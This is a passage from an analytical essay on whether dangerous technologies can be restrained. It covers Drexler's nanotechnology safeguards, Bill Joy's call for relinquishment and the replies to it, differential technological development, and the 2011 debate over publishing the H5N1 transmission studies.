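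The argument about inspection is stronger than the one about the lack of a natural dividing line. Governments often set somewhat arbitrary limits on a continuous scale, such as speed limits, and people can obey them. Such limits are hard to maintain mainly when each country gains by exceeding them and expects others to do so undetected. Negotiators could settle for an arbitrary limit if inspectors could detect violations, but without detection even an obvious limit would give little protection.

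Drexler also rejected suppression by force. Because inspection would be difficult, a state that wanted to stop the research everywhere would have to conquer and occupy hostile powers armed with nuclear weapons. It would then have to restrain its own scientists and watch the whole world indefinitely. If it failed, a threat would eventually emerge in secret, after the conqueror had prevented open work on defences.

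Drexler still saw a role for opponents of new technology, because people would need "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until they had prepared for them. He wanted activists to push for redirecting research rather than ending it. He also defended free speech on technical matters, so his plan would restrain construction and some publication but leave discussion open.

### The options for going ahead

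If nobody can stop the research, a democracy might try to win the race alone and in secret. Drexler thought a project involving so many people for so many years could not stay hidden. Soviet intelligence would learn of it, fear a decisive weapon, and perhaps advise an attack while the Soviet Union could still win. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead with policies that did not look like preparations for war.

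Drexler also doubted that the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union would survive nanotechnology. A country could lag several years behind in earlier weapons and still keep a rough military balance, but he thought that lagging a single day behind an opponent with fast replicators could be fatal.

In 1986, Drexler treated cooperative development as a serious option. He argued that arms-control negotiators try to hinder each other and dispute the meaning of words, while engineers on a joint project share a goal and a language of mathematics and diagrams. The United States and the Soviet Union had already flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s. He added that inspectors could verify an arms-control agreement on nanotechnology only by working constantly in each other's laboratories, which would require almost as much trust as a joint project.

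Drexler objected that cooperation could make the two sides equal without making them safe. Two gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly matched, but the one who shoots first can win. A joint programme might give both sides dangerous weapons and neither side a defence. It would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents, which he thought would require a new kind of defence.

### Drexler's plan: a careful lead and active shields

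Drexler's plan combined parts of most of these strategies. The democracies would keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", run the work through institutions as open as their task allowed, and invite the Soviet Union to take part. The plan had to cover the period between the first dangerous replicators and the first good defences against them. He thought this period was almost unavoidable, because a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.

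In chapter 11 Drexler explains how the leaders could get through that period. They could give each replicator a counter that limited how many copies it could make, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. He thought such measures would make accidents fairly easy to prevent, but that theft would be much harder to stop because thieves are intelligent. To reduce the motive for stealing or reinventing assemblers, the leaders would offer everyone limited assemblers that made only the products their designers had programmed.

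Scientists would still need assemblers that they could program freely, so Drexler imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors would surround the space, and an attempt to break in would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. Users could send in instructions and receive results, but no physical object could leave, so they could safely build even a voracious replicator inside. Manufacturers could make the useful designs outside with limited assemblers after a public safety review, which would delay their release much as staged release delays a scientific result.

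He also recommends secrecy. In the same chapter, under the heading "Hiding Information", he proposes that the leaders destroy their records of how they made the first assemblers, or make those records inaccessible. They could also divide the work so that no one knew more than a small part of it. The early protein machines would soon be obsolete, so losing the designs would hamper imitators without slowing the leaders. In chapter 12, he lists secrecy about the first assemblers among the ways to buy time.

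The secrecy is consistent with Drexler's objections to suppression. He was willing to publish the general idea, an idea hazard, while hiding the details, a data hazard. He also accepted the first premise of the rediscovery argument but did not conclude that silence was pointless. He wrote that secrecy could only delay development, because the desire for power would eventually drive others to succeed. Preventing that indefinitely would take universal policing on a totalitarian scale, which he considered about as dangerous as the replicators. But he thought a delay was worthwhile if the leaders used it to build defences.

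Drexler proposed defences he called active shields, automated systems that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack germs. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would invent threats and shields inside sealed laboratories and set them against each other. They would test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space before using them on Earth.

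A shield also had to protect people without threatening anyone. Drexler illustrated this with a space-based system that would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's. No general would have day-to-day command of it, so neither side could use it to attack.

### Where the plan is weak

The plan needs a leader that others can trust. Drexler asks readers to "pretend for the moment" that the good guys make the leader's policy, and relies on checks and balances, a free press and public scrutiny to keep it honest. These safeguards are reasonable against ordinary abuses of power, but he gives less reason to think they would survive once one government suddenly held more power than any in history and no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers.

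Drexler also relies on something close to the suppression by force that he rejects. In chapter 11 he admits that nobody could predict the result of an open arms race between powers with assemblers. He expects the leading power to avoid one by using its temporary military advantage to keep opponents from catching up. The shields would then face only attackers who had gathered their resources in secret. In chapter 12 he tells the democracies to reassure opponents by leaving every government in control of its own territory, but it is hard to see how they could do that while stopping a determined government from building assemblers.

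Drexler's argument about inspection also weakens the plan. If nobody can tell whether a secret laboratory is close to success, the leaders cannot tell how far ahead they are. They might slow down when a rival is about to overtake them, or rush because they fear a rival that does not exist.

Sealed laboratories would contain replicators but, by design, let information out. Thousands of people could use the laboratories to perfect a destructive replicator and share the program for making it, so anyone who later obtained an unrestricted assembler would have a tested design. Drexler accepted wide experimentation because it would speed up preparations for the day an outsider built something dangerous. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk depends on whether defenders learn faster than attackers.

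Nobody had designed an active shield, and Drexler acknowledged that he could not accurately describe the threats or the shields. But he argued that shields were possible, because cells have resisted viruses through a billion years of competition and defenders usually have prepared positions, local knowledge and more resources than an invader. He added that automated engineering systems working a million times faster than people could do a million years of design work on a shield within a year.

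These arguments make a defence plausible but do not show that it would be good enough. Immune systems often fail, and a species can survive those failures because some of its members do. A replicator that could destroy the biosphere in days would leave no survivors. The million years of design work also depend on extremely capable AI, which Drexler considered dangerous too, and attackers with similar systems could use them. He knew that the hardest part of his plan was unsolved, but he preferred it because he believed that every way of stopping the research would end with someone building assemblers before anyone had a shield.

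### Smalley's attack and the act of 2003

*Engines of Creation* won Drexler a large following, especially in Silicon Valley, and in 1986 he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare people for nanotechnology. The word came from the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi, who, as MIT Technology Review notes, used it in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler made it famous. Researchers in chemistry, materials and electronics then applied it to almost any work with very small structures, and that was the work governments funded. President Bill Clinton announced a national programme in January 2000, and McCray observes that the scientists and officials who designed it largely ignored Drexler.

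Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, became Drexler's best-known critic. According to Toumey, Smalley had once called himself a fan of Drexler's and given copies of Drexler's books to influential people at Rice University. In September 2001, a year after Bill Joy's call to give up such research had brought runaway replicators to wider attention, Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible. He said that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the ones they held. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules precisely without them.

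The dispute ended bitterly in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, and he accused Drexler of frightening children with a monster that could never exist. If assemblers were impossible, as he claimed, nobody needed to fear them, and a government could fund the rest of the field without arguing about grey goo.

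That same month President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Congress asked for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves through their own chemistry, could work as a method of manufacture. It did not ask for a study of Drexler's proposed method, in which machines would put molecules in place. Congress also asked for a study of responsible development, covering the self-replicating machines Drexler had warned about, their release into the environment and defensive technologies.

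In 2006, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reported on whether Drexler's form of nanotechnology was feasible. According to Drexler's summary, reproduced in The New Atlantis, the report concluded that only experiments could settle the question. That conclusion supported neither Drexler's confidence nor Smalley's claim that the technology was impossible.

### Drexler gives up the replicator

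In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living machines that copied themselves. A desktop factory could use molecular tools fixed in place, run on prepared chemicals, and be controlled from outside. It could make parts for more factories, so production could still grow quickly, but it could not move or live off the environment.

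In the June 2004 article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler explained that systems without self-replicating machines would also be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, including competition between states.

This changed his case against suppression, because he now thought that people could rule out at least one part of the technology. In 1986 he had said that there was no line at which to stop. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should ban the construction of anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. Once industry no longer needed such machines, it was fairly clear what a ban would cover, and little would be lost by imposing one. Inspectors would still struggle to find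 a small secret project, and a state that wanted a weapon might ignore the ban.

Drexler blamed the fear of grey goo for the field's neglect. In *Nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote that the coalition that won government funding had obscured Feynman's vision partly because it feared public concern about the dangers. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* offers a similar explanation, that the grey goo picture kept many scientists from taking Drexler seriously. Both accounts come from people who wanted molecular manufacturing to be funded, although Smalley, on the other side, also thought talk of danger was bad for funding.

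The fear did not stop governments from funding nanotechnology in the broad sense, since Congress authorised billions of dollars after several years of publicity about grey goo. It may have hurt the much smaller field that Drexler cared about, but that field had other problems. Leading chemists thought his machines would not work, and McCray notes that Drexler was controversial partly because he did no conventional laboratory research. Nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from that of scientific disbelief.

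If the warnings did discourage funding, Drexler helped bring about a form of suppression he had argued against. Scientists and officials could have withheld the money without agreeing on a treaty, defining which research was off limits or inspecting laboratories. That would be some evidence against his claim that restraint must fail, but only if molecular manufacturing was feasible, since otherwise there was nothing to restrain.

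### What Drexler kept and what he changed

Drexler continued to warn about military and political uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interviewed him in 2007 about the benefits and dangers of nanotechnology. The headline, *The stealth threat*, is reminiscent of the surveillance devices in his first book.

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler wrote of "atomically precise manufacturing" because, according to a review by FEE, a free-market think tank, he considered "nanotechnology", the word he had made famous, tainted by hype and bureaucratic mismanagement. His main example was a garage-sized factory that makes cars. Foresight Institute's *A bird's eye view of half a century of nanotechnology* suggests that the book is restrained because of his earlier disputes with Smalley and others.

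In its notes on a 2015 conversation with Drexler, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) stresses the differences between the manufacturing systems in *Engines of Creation*, those in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), and later proposals by other people. Critics had accused Drexler of refusing to change his original idea, but they were wrong, at least about self-replicating machines.

He had also become more patient about policy. In 1986 he had urged people to build institutions and plan defences long before the technology arrived. Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded the view that major efforts to promote policy research would be premature until credible assessments of feasibility were more widely accepted, because such research would have little immediate effect. Waiting is sensible when money is limited and few people believe in the technology. But if the technology is feasible, experts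 might not agree that it is until someone is close to building it, leaving little time to prepare defences.

On AI, Drexler kept more of his original view. In *Engines of Creation* he had warned that advanced AI systems might gain enough knowledge and power to displace people. He wanted engineers to build many different systems that could check one another. One design he described, the Agora system, would consist of many simple programs selling each other specialised services.

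The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* connects Drexler's later work on AI risk with Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal from his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could obtain very advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, without building a single agent that pursued long-term aims of its own. These services could automate much of AI research while people continued to direct it.

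By 2019 Drexler was giving similar advice about both technologies. He argued that industry could have molecular manufacturing without free-living replicators, and that people could have powerful AI without building a unified, independent agent. In each case he steered developers towards a version that offered most of the benefits and gave them less reason to build the most dangerous machine. This works best with developers who want those benefits. To deal with developers who want a weapon, Phoenix and Drexler turned to arms control, which Drexler had doubted in 1986.

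## Bill Joy's call to give up research, and the replies

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment". He meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Drexler had argued in 1986 that nobody could stop the development of nanotechnology, and Joy felt reassured by his book when he read it at the time. Physicists later persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1998 a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive within his lifetime, and in 1999 a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He reread Drexler, found some of the proposed safeguards naive,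 and came to the opposite conclusion.

### Joy's argument

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because each could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but one robot can become many. Even a small release of an engineered virus or microscopic machines could therefore do widespread harm, and a laboratory accident could be as bad as an attack.

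Joy also argued that the new technologies could let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually needed large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

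Joy then rejected defence as a solution. He thought Drexler's active shields might malfunction like an immune system that attacks its own body, and destroy the biosphere they were supposed to protect. He expected any shield against engineered organisms or robots to come too late, or to have side effects as dangerous as the threat. He told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, because an attacker needs only one that works. He also dismissed escaping into space, because people would probably take the problem with them.

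If small groups can cause unlimited harm and nobody can defend against it, the only option left is to prevent the means from existing. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim about defence. Joy showed that a perfect defence is implausible, but an imperfect one might still stop an outbreak before it became a catastrophe. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough to cause such harm was also stronger than his evidence. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and more than twenty-five years later nobody has built one. His worry about engineered viruses has held up better, because it required only improvements to techniques biologists already had.

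### The precedents and the problem of checking

Joy treated the atomic bomb as a warning. Physicists began work on it because they feared Hitler, but the project continued after Germany's defeat, and Joy thought this was probably due to momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the plan failed amid Soviet and American distrust.

Joy cited biological weapons as a case where relinquishment had succeeded. The United States had unilaterally, and without preconditions, given up developing them. Joy explained the decision as self-interested, because the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but other states and terrorists could then easily copy them and threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned such restraint into international law. Joy hoped that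 the abolition of nuclear weapons would follow and make relinquishment a habit.

Joy agreed with Drexler that compliance would be harder to check than it was for nuclear weapons. The new technologies gave off no radioactivity and did not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. He proposed a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, that would monitor laboratories and computer networks. Companies would have to reveal more of their work in return for new intellectual property protections. Scientists would take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

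The biological weapons treaty was a poor model for Joy's proposal because it had no inspection system. Its members were negotiating one when he wrote, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The chemical weapons treaty, which does provide for inspections, would have been a better model.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was renouncing biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik,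 the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who also defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

This damages Joy's case. For well over a decade, a state hid a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and the technologies he feared most would need far fewer people and much smaller buildings. One side's restraint also did not lead the other to hold back, even with a treaty in force.

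The American decision may still have been right. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, so it could deter a biological attack without biological weapons of its own, and it stopped creating methods that others could copy. Joy's explanation requires only that stopping made the country safer. That reasoning is harder to apply to a technology with large civilian benefits, or to one that would give its first owner an advantage nothing else could offset.

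The treaty also restrained much less than Joy wanted. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It leaves biological research open, and the United States continued to study dangerous organisms for defence. Of the five objects of restraint, the treaty limits construction and hardly touches research or publication. Joy used it to support limits on the pursuit of knowledge, but it is better evidence that states will accept a narrow ban on weapons.

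### Kurzweil: a broad ban would drive research underground

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology could not be shut down like a single programme, because it was the result of a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, and countless separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. He also argued that trying to stop it would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases, and would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

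Joy's best answer is that an underground group depends on what everyone else has published and built. He told Huang, in *How much do we need to know?* (2006), that he did not know how anyone could defend themselves if researchers made powerful biological tools available to everyone, including people with bad intent. A terrorist who had to invent those tools would advance much more slowly than one who could buy them. This answer works for small groups but is weak for a government that can secretly fund a whole field, as the Soviet government did.

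Kurzweil used computer viruses as a test case for defence. Some people had once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they ran on, but he wrote that antivirus measures had held the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers. Joy had already replied in his essay that a computer virus can at worst disable machines and networks. He later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that people were lucky nobody had sent round a virus that erased their disks. If so, the damage stayed low partly because attackers held back.

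Kurzweil thought a deadlier threat would prompt a much stronger response. It probably would, but a new vaccine would still take much longer to reach people than a software fix takes to reach computers.

Another objection, often associated with Kurzweil, is that a broad ban would need totalitarian control. He did not make it in his 2000 reply, but he did in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and Drexler had made a similar point in 1986. Reiss asked Joy whether he wanted to control technology through the kind of intrusion on liberties that he criticised in the war on terrorism. Joy answered that scientists should police themselves and that centralised government schemes do not work. He added that people might have to give up some powerful technology to keep their civil liberties, since a government frightened of what individuals could do might take those liberties away.

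The second point is stronger than the first. Kurzweil's alternative to giving up research included computer-assisted police surveillance, so continuing the research could also reduce people's privacy. But self-policing cannot stop a scientist who refuses to take part, and Joy had proposed monitoring on a huge scale because promises were not enough.

### More: a ban cannot work and would be wrong

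The philosopher Max More made two objections in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, which wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. First, he argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. Second, like Drexler, he thought a partial ban would be worse than none, since only responsible people would obey it. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on defences against them.

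Joy could answer that the United States renounced biological weapons without needing any other country's agreement. A country can also gain from a ban that other countries don't join if the main danger is an accident in its own laboratories or the theft of its own results. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a film villain than about an ordinary business venture that ended in a disaster nobody had foreseen. A national law would reduce that risk at home, but it would do little about a hostile state, which is the case More had in mind.

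More also objected on ethical grounds. Billions of people suffer from illness, hunger and old age, and he thought it appalling to hold back technologies that might help them. When Reiss put this point to him, Joy replied in general terms that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine, and that addressing poverty did not require rapid growth. Joy was right that cheap measures could save many lives, but they do not cure cancer, and a society can supply clean water and study genetics at the same time. His reply shows that some of the benefits could wait, but they may still be large.

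The two men also disagreed about values, a dispute that evidence about enforcement could not settle. More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily think it the most ethical choice, because he valued the unrestricted search for knowledge and progress beyond present human limits. His factual judgements have aged unevenly. He called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence, and said that AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it.

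### Dertouzos: nobody can judge the consequences in advance

Michael Dertouzos, director of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked Joy's confidence in prediction. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he recalled that engineers built shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and that the US Defense Department's research agency built an early network in 1970 to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which had not been their purpose. Radar began as a military technology and became essential to civil aviation. Dertouzos wrote that people could not agree even in hindsight whether cars had been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to decide in advance which technologies to forgo.

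*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* continued the argument in the magazine, and Kurzweil defended this part of Joy's case. He wrote that nobody has to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger when any college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen.

Joy's essay contains a further answer, because he shared Dertouzos's low opinion of foresight but drew the opposite conclusion. After a career of trying to make software reliable, he believed that engineers overestimate their ability to design things that work as intended. Ignorance of the consequences is a good reason to experiment when people can undo a mistake, but a self-copying organism may be impossible to recall, which makes the same ignorance a reason for caution.

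Dertouzos wanted people to stay ready to stop when danger was imminent, but Joy doubted that there would be a recognisable moment to stop. The last step before the first nuclear test was large and difficult, whereas he thought a breakthrough in self-replication might come suddenly. Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. Even if that is true, the ratio matters less when one person in a million can do harm that all the others cannot repair.

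The objection is stronger against a ban on a broad field than against a ban on a particular kind of object, such as a machine that can reproduce in the wild, because a broad ban would also block unexpected benefits.

### Where Joy and Kurzweil agreed

Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment and said he and Joy differed over how finely to draw the limits. He supported a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against developing machines that could replicate in a natural environment, and mentioned a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to receive its instructions from a secure central computer, so a machine cut off from that computer could not keep copying itself. Even Max More accepted voluntary limits of this kind where a safer route existed.

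Joy never listed the research he would forbid, so it is hard to say how much further he wanted to go. He told Reiss that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions, and that he had written a book of prescriptions but was not satisfied with them. The essay sometimes refers to relinquishing whole fields and sometimes to relinquishing "certain" technologies within them. His proposal therefore had a broad version and a narrow one, and Kurzweil and More attacked the broad one.

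Joy and Kurzweil took the same side in 2005, when the US government put the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, into a public database. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005), published in the *New York Times*, objected to the release. As the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* reports, they called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Kurzweil accepted limits on information about a virus, which went beyond limits on machines. Joy asked for a large version of the defensive effort he had dismissed five years earlier.

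In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) announced that his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for work on pandemics and biological defence, including new vaccines, antiviral drugs and rapid tests. "We can't pick the future, but we can steer the future," he told his audience. He wanted companies to buy insurance against the catastrophes they might cause, so that the most dangerous work would become expensive. He still thought more technology could not solve the whole problem and wanted to limit access to some information. But he now told Huang that such limits could greatly reduce the risk without giving up much innovation. This claim was narrower than the one he had made in 2000, and much closer to Kurzweil's.

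### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the name "differential technological development" to a position between Joy's and More's. He thought people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how quickly and in what order technologies arrived. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack, which was also Drexler's aim. For biology, he wanted more work on vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

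A made-up example shows why the order matters. Suppose a tool for making new viruses will become widely available in 2040, and a system for detecting and stopping any new virus will be ready in 2045. In each year between, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will cause a disaster. The danger ends once the defence is ready.

| What people change | Tool arrives | Defence arrives | Years without protection | Chance of a disaster |
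|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 | 2045 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Speed up the defence by three years | 2040 | 2042 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Delay the tool by three years | 2043 | 2045 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Bring both forward by three years | 2037 | 2042 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Delay both by three years | 2043 | 2048 | 5 | 9.6% |

Both technologies arrive in every row, so a delay would still be worth having even if the rediscovery argument were entirely correct. The benefit depends on how the delay changes the gap between the two dates. Three years of silence about the tool would more than halve the risk if work on the defence continued at full speed, but would achieve nothing if the silence also delayed the defence by three years.

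In his lecture notes *Differential progress and information hazards*, Cotton-Barratt explains when speed alone would be the right goal. If progress is a single path with a dangerous stretch in the middle, people should cross that stretch as fast as they can. If there are several kinds of progress, such as technology and the ability to cooperate, the total risk also depends on the route. He suggests it is usually easier to speed something up than to slow it down, which favours paying for defences over trying to obstruct attackers. In his example, both approaches give the same result, so a government should choose whichever is cheaper and more likely to work.

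### Later versions

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, extended the idea from threats to human survival to technological risks in general. They distinguished several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the risky technology less likely to cause harm. A defensive technology protects people from the harm. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, and may leave people with less reason to build the dangerous version. Drexler's desktop factory, which could manufacture goods without free-living replicators, was a substitute in this sense. Research funders can use the classification to decide what to look for, even when they cannot slow the dangerous work.

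In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that relies much more on acceleration. He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others. His examples include better ventilation and air filtering against disease, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

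Buterin differs from Drexler mainly over concentrated power. Drexler's plan needed a trustworthy leader who would stay ahead of everyone else. Buterin distrusted any small group with that much control, and hoped that widely available defences would protect people without anyone having to decide who the good side was. In a January 2025 update, he conceded that defences might not arrive in time if very powerful AI came soon. He suggested making users, developers and owners of AI systems legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he suggested building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, though this would need the international coordination that the rest of his plan was designed to avoid.

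### Technologies that help both sides

All these versions assume that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that some technologies both raise and lower risk. A biologist who learns how a virus escapes a vaccine can use that knowledge to design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. In the table's last row, the defence is late because it depends on the same research as the weapon. Even a purely protective product can encourage an attack, since a government that has vaccinated its own soldiers against a disease can more safely use it against another country's soldiers.

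Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He thought that work advancing both attack and defence equally had no net effect on security, unless responsible countries did it first and increased their lead. That exception brings back Drexler's problem of deciding whom to trust with the lead, and two rival governments would disagree about that.

The objection applies more to some technologies than others. Air filters and protective masks offer little to someone trying to design a virus, and they work against diseases nobody has identified yet. A funder can support those first without settling the harder cases. For work that helps both attackers and defenders, the decision is often about a single experiment or paper, and whoever decides has to estimate which side would benefit more and how soon.

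## Bird flu experiments: whether to publish

In 2011 two research groups separately produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Scientists, journal editors and officials spent months arguing about whether to publish the details. Both papers eventually appeared, and the argument in the United States shifted to whether anyone should do such experiments.

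The H5N1 virus mainly infects birds. By the end of 2011 doctors had confirmed nearly 600 human cases since 2003, and more than half of those patients had died, although mild cases probably went uncounted. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and virologists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily. The experiments suggested that it could, because ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do.

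### The request to remove details

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent one to *Nature*. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both. On 20 December the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Only selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant*.

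In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea but withhold the data. It thought governments needed to know that H5N1 could start a pandemic, but feared that the specific findings would let others make the virus.

The board could not enforce its advice. But NIH agreed with it, and both journals held the papers, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier's colleague Albert Osterhaus said their group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

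On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They defended the work but said that governments and the public needed time to discuss it. They extended the pause and ended it a year later, although laboratories with American funding had to wait for new US rules. The moratorium did not settle the dispute over the two finished papers.

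### Why partial publication failed

In December 2011 the US government was still trying to create a system for giving the details only to some scientists, according to its statement in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *h5n1 transmissable research key documents at 1 jan 2012* (2012). Officials would have had to decide which scientists, in which countries, had a legitimate need to know, and how to stop them from passing the information on. By the end of March 2012 they still had no workable arrangement.

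Export law made the plan harder to carry out. The United States controls the export of some technical information about dangerous pathogens but exempts research that scientists publish openly. If the researchers restricted the readership, they could lose that exemption and might then need a licence to send the details abroad. Many of the health officials who most needed the details worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating. The Dutch government treated even open publication as an export. It required Fouchier to obtain a licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and he did so under protest in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015.

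Editors, reviewers, board members and colleagues had already read the manuscripts, and the audience in Malta had heard about Fouchier's work. Nobody could be sure of recovering every copy, which made leaks more likely. Redaction could still help, because a manuscript on a reviewer's computer is much harder for an outsider to find than an article in *Science*.

Restricting the details could also have damaged cooperation between countries. Laboratories depend on governments to send them samples of new flu viruses, and Indonesia stopped sending them in 2007 because it feared that companies would use its samples to make vaccines it could not afford. Under a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) agreement, countries were to share viruses in return for better access to vaccines and other benefits. WHO warned in December that the new research could undermine the agreement. In February it brought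 flu experts and others together in Geneva, and they concluded that publishing the whole papers later would do more for public health than quickly publishing parts of them.

Most of these obstacles came from a lack of preparation. A government could write an exemption into its export law and set up a secure system before anyone needed it. In 2013, researchers withheld a botulinum toxin sequence and published the rest of their work with the help of a single journal. The H5N1 case is therefore good evidence that officials could not improvise controlled sharing for dozens of countries within a few months, but weaker evidence that it could never work.

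### The board changes its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasoning on both sides.

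The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier had by then explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from earlier accounts. The minority thought that Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain and that his paper would directly help someone who wanted to make one. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his group had used less virulent strains.

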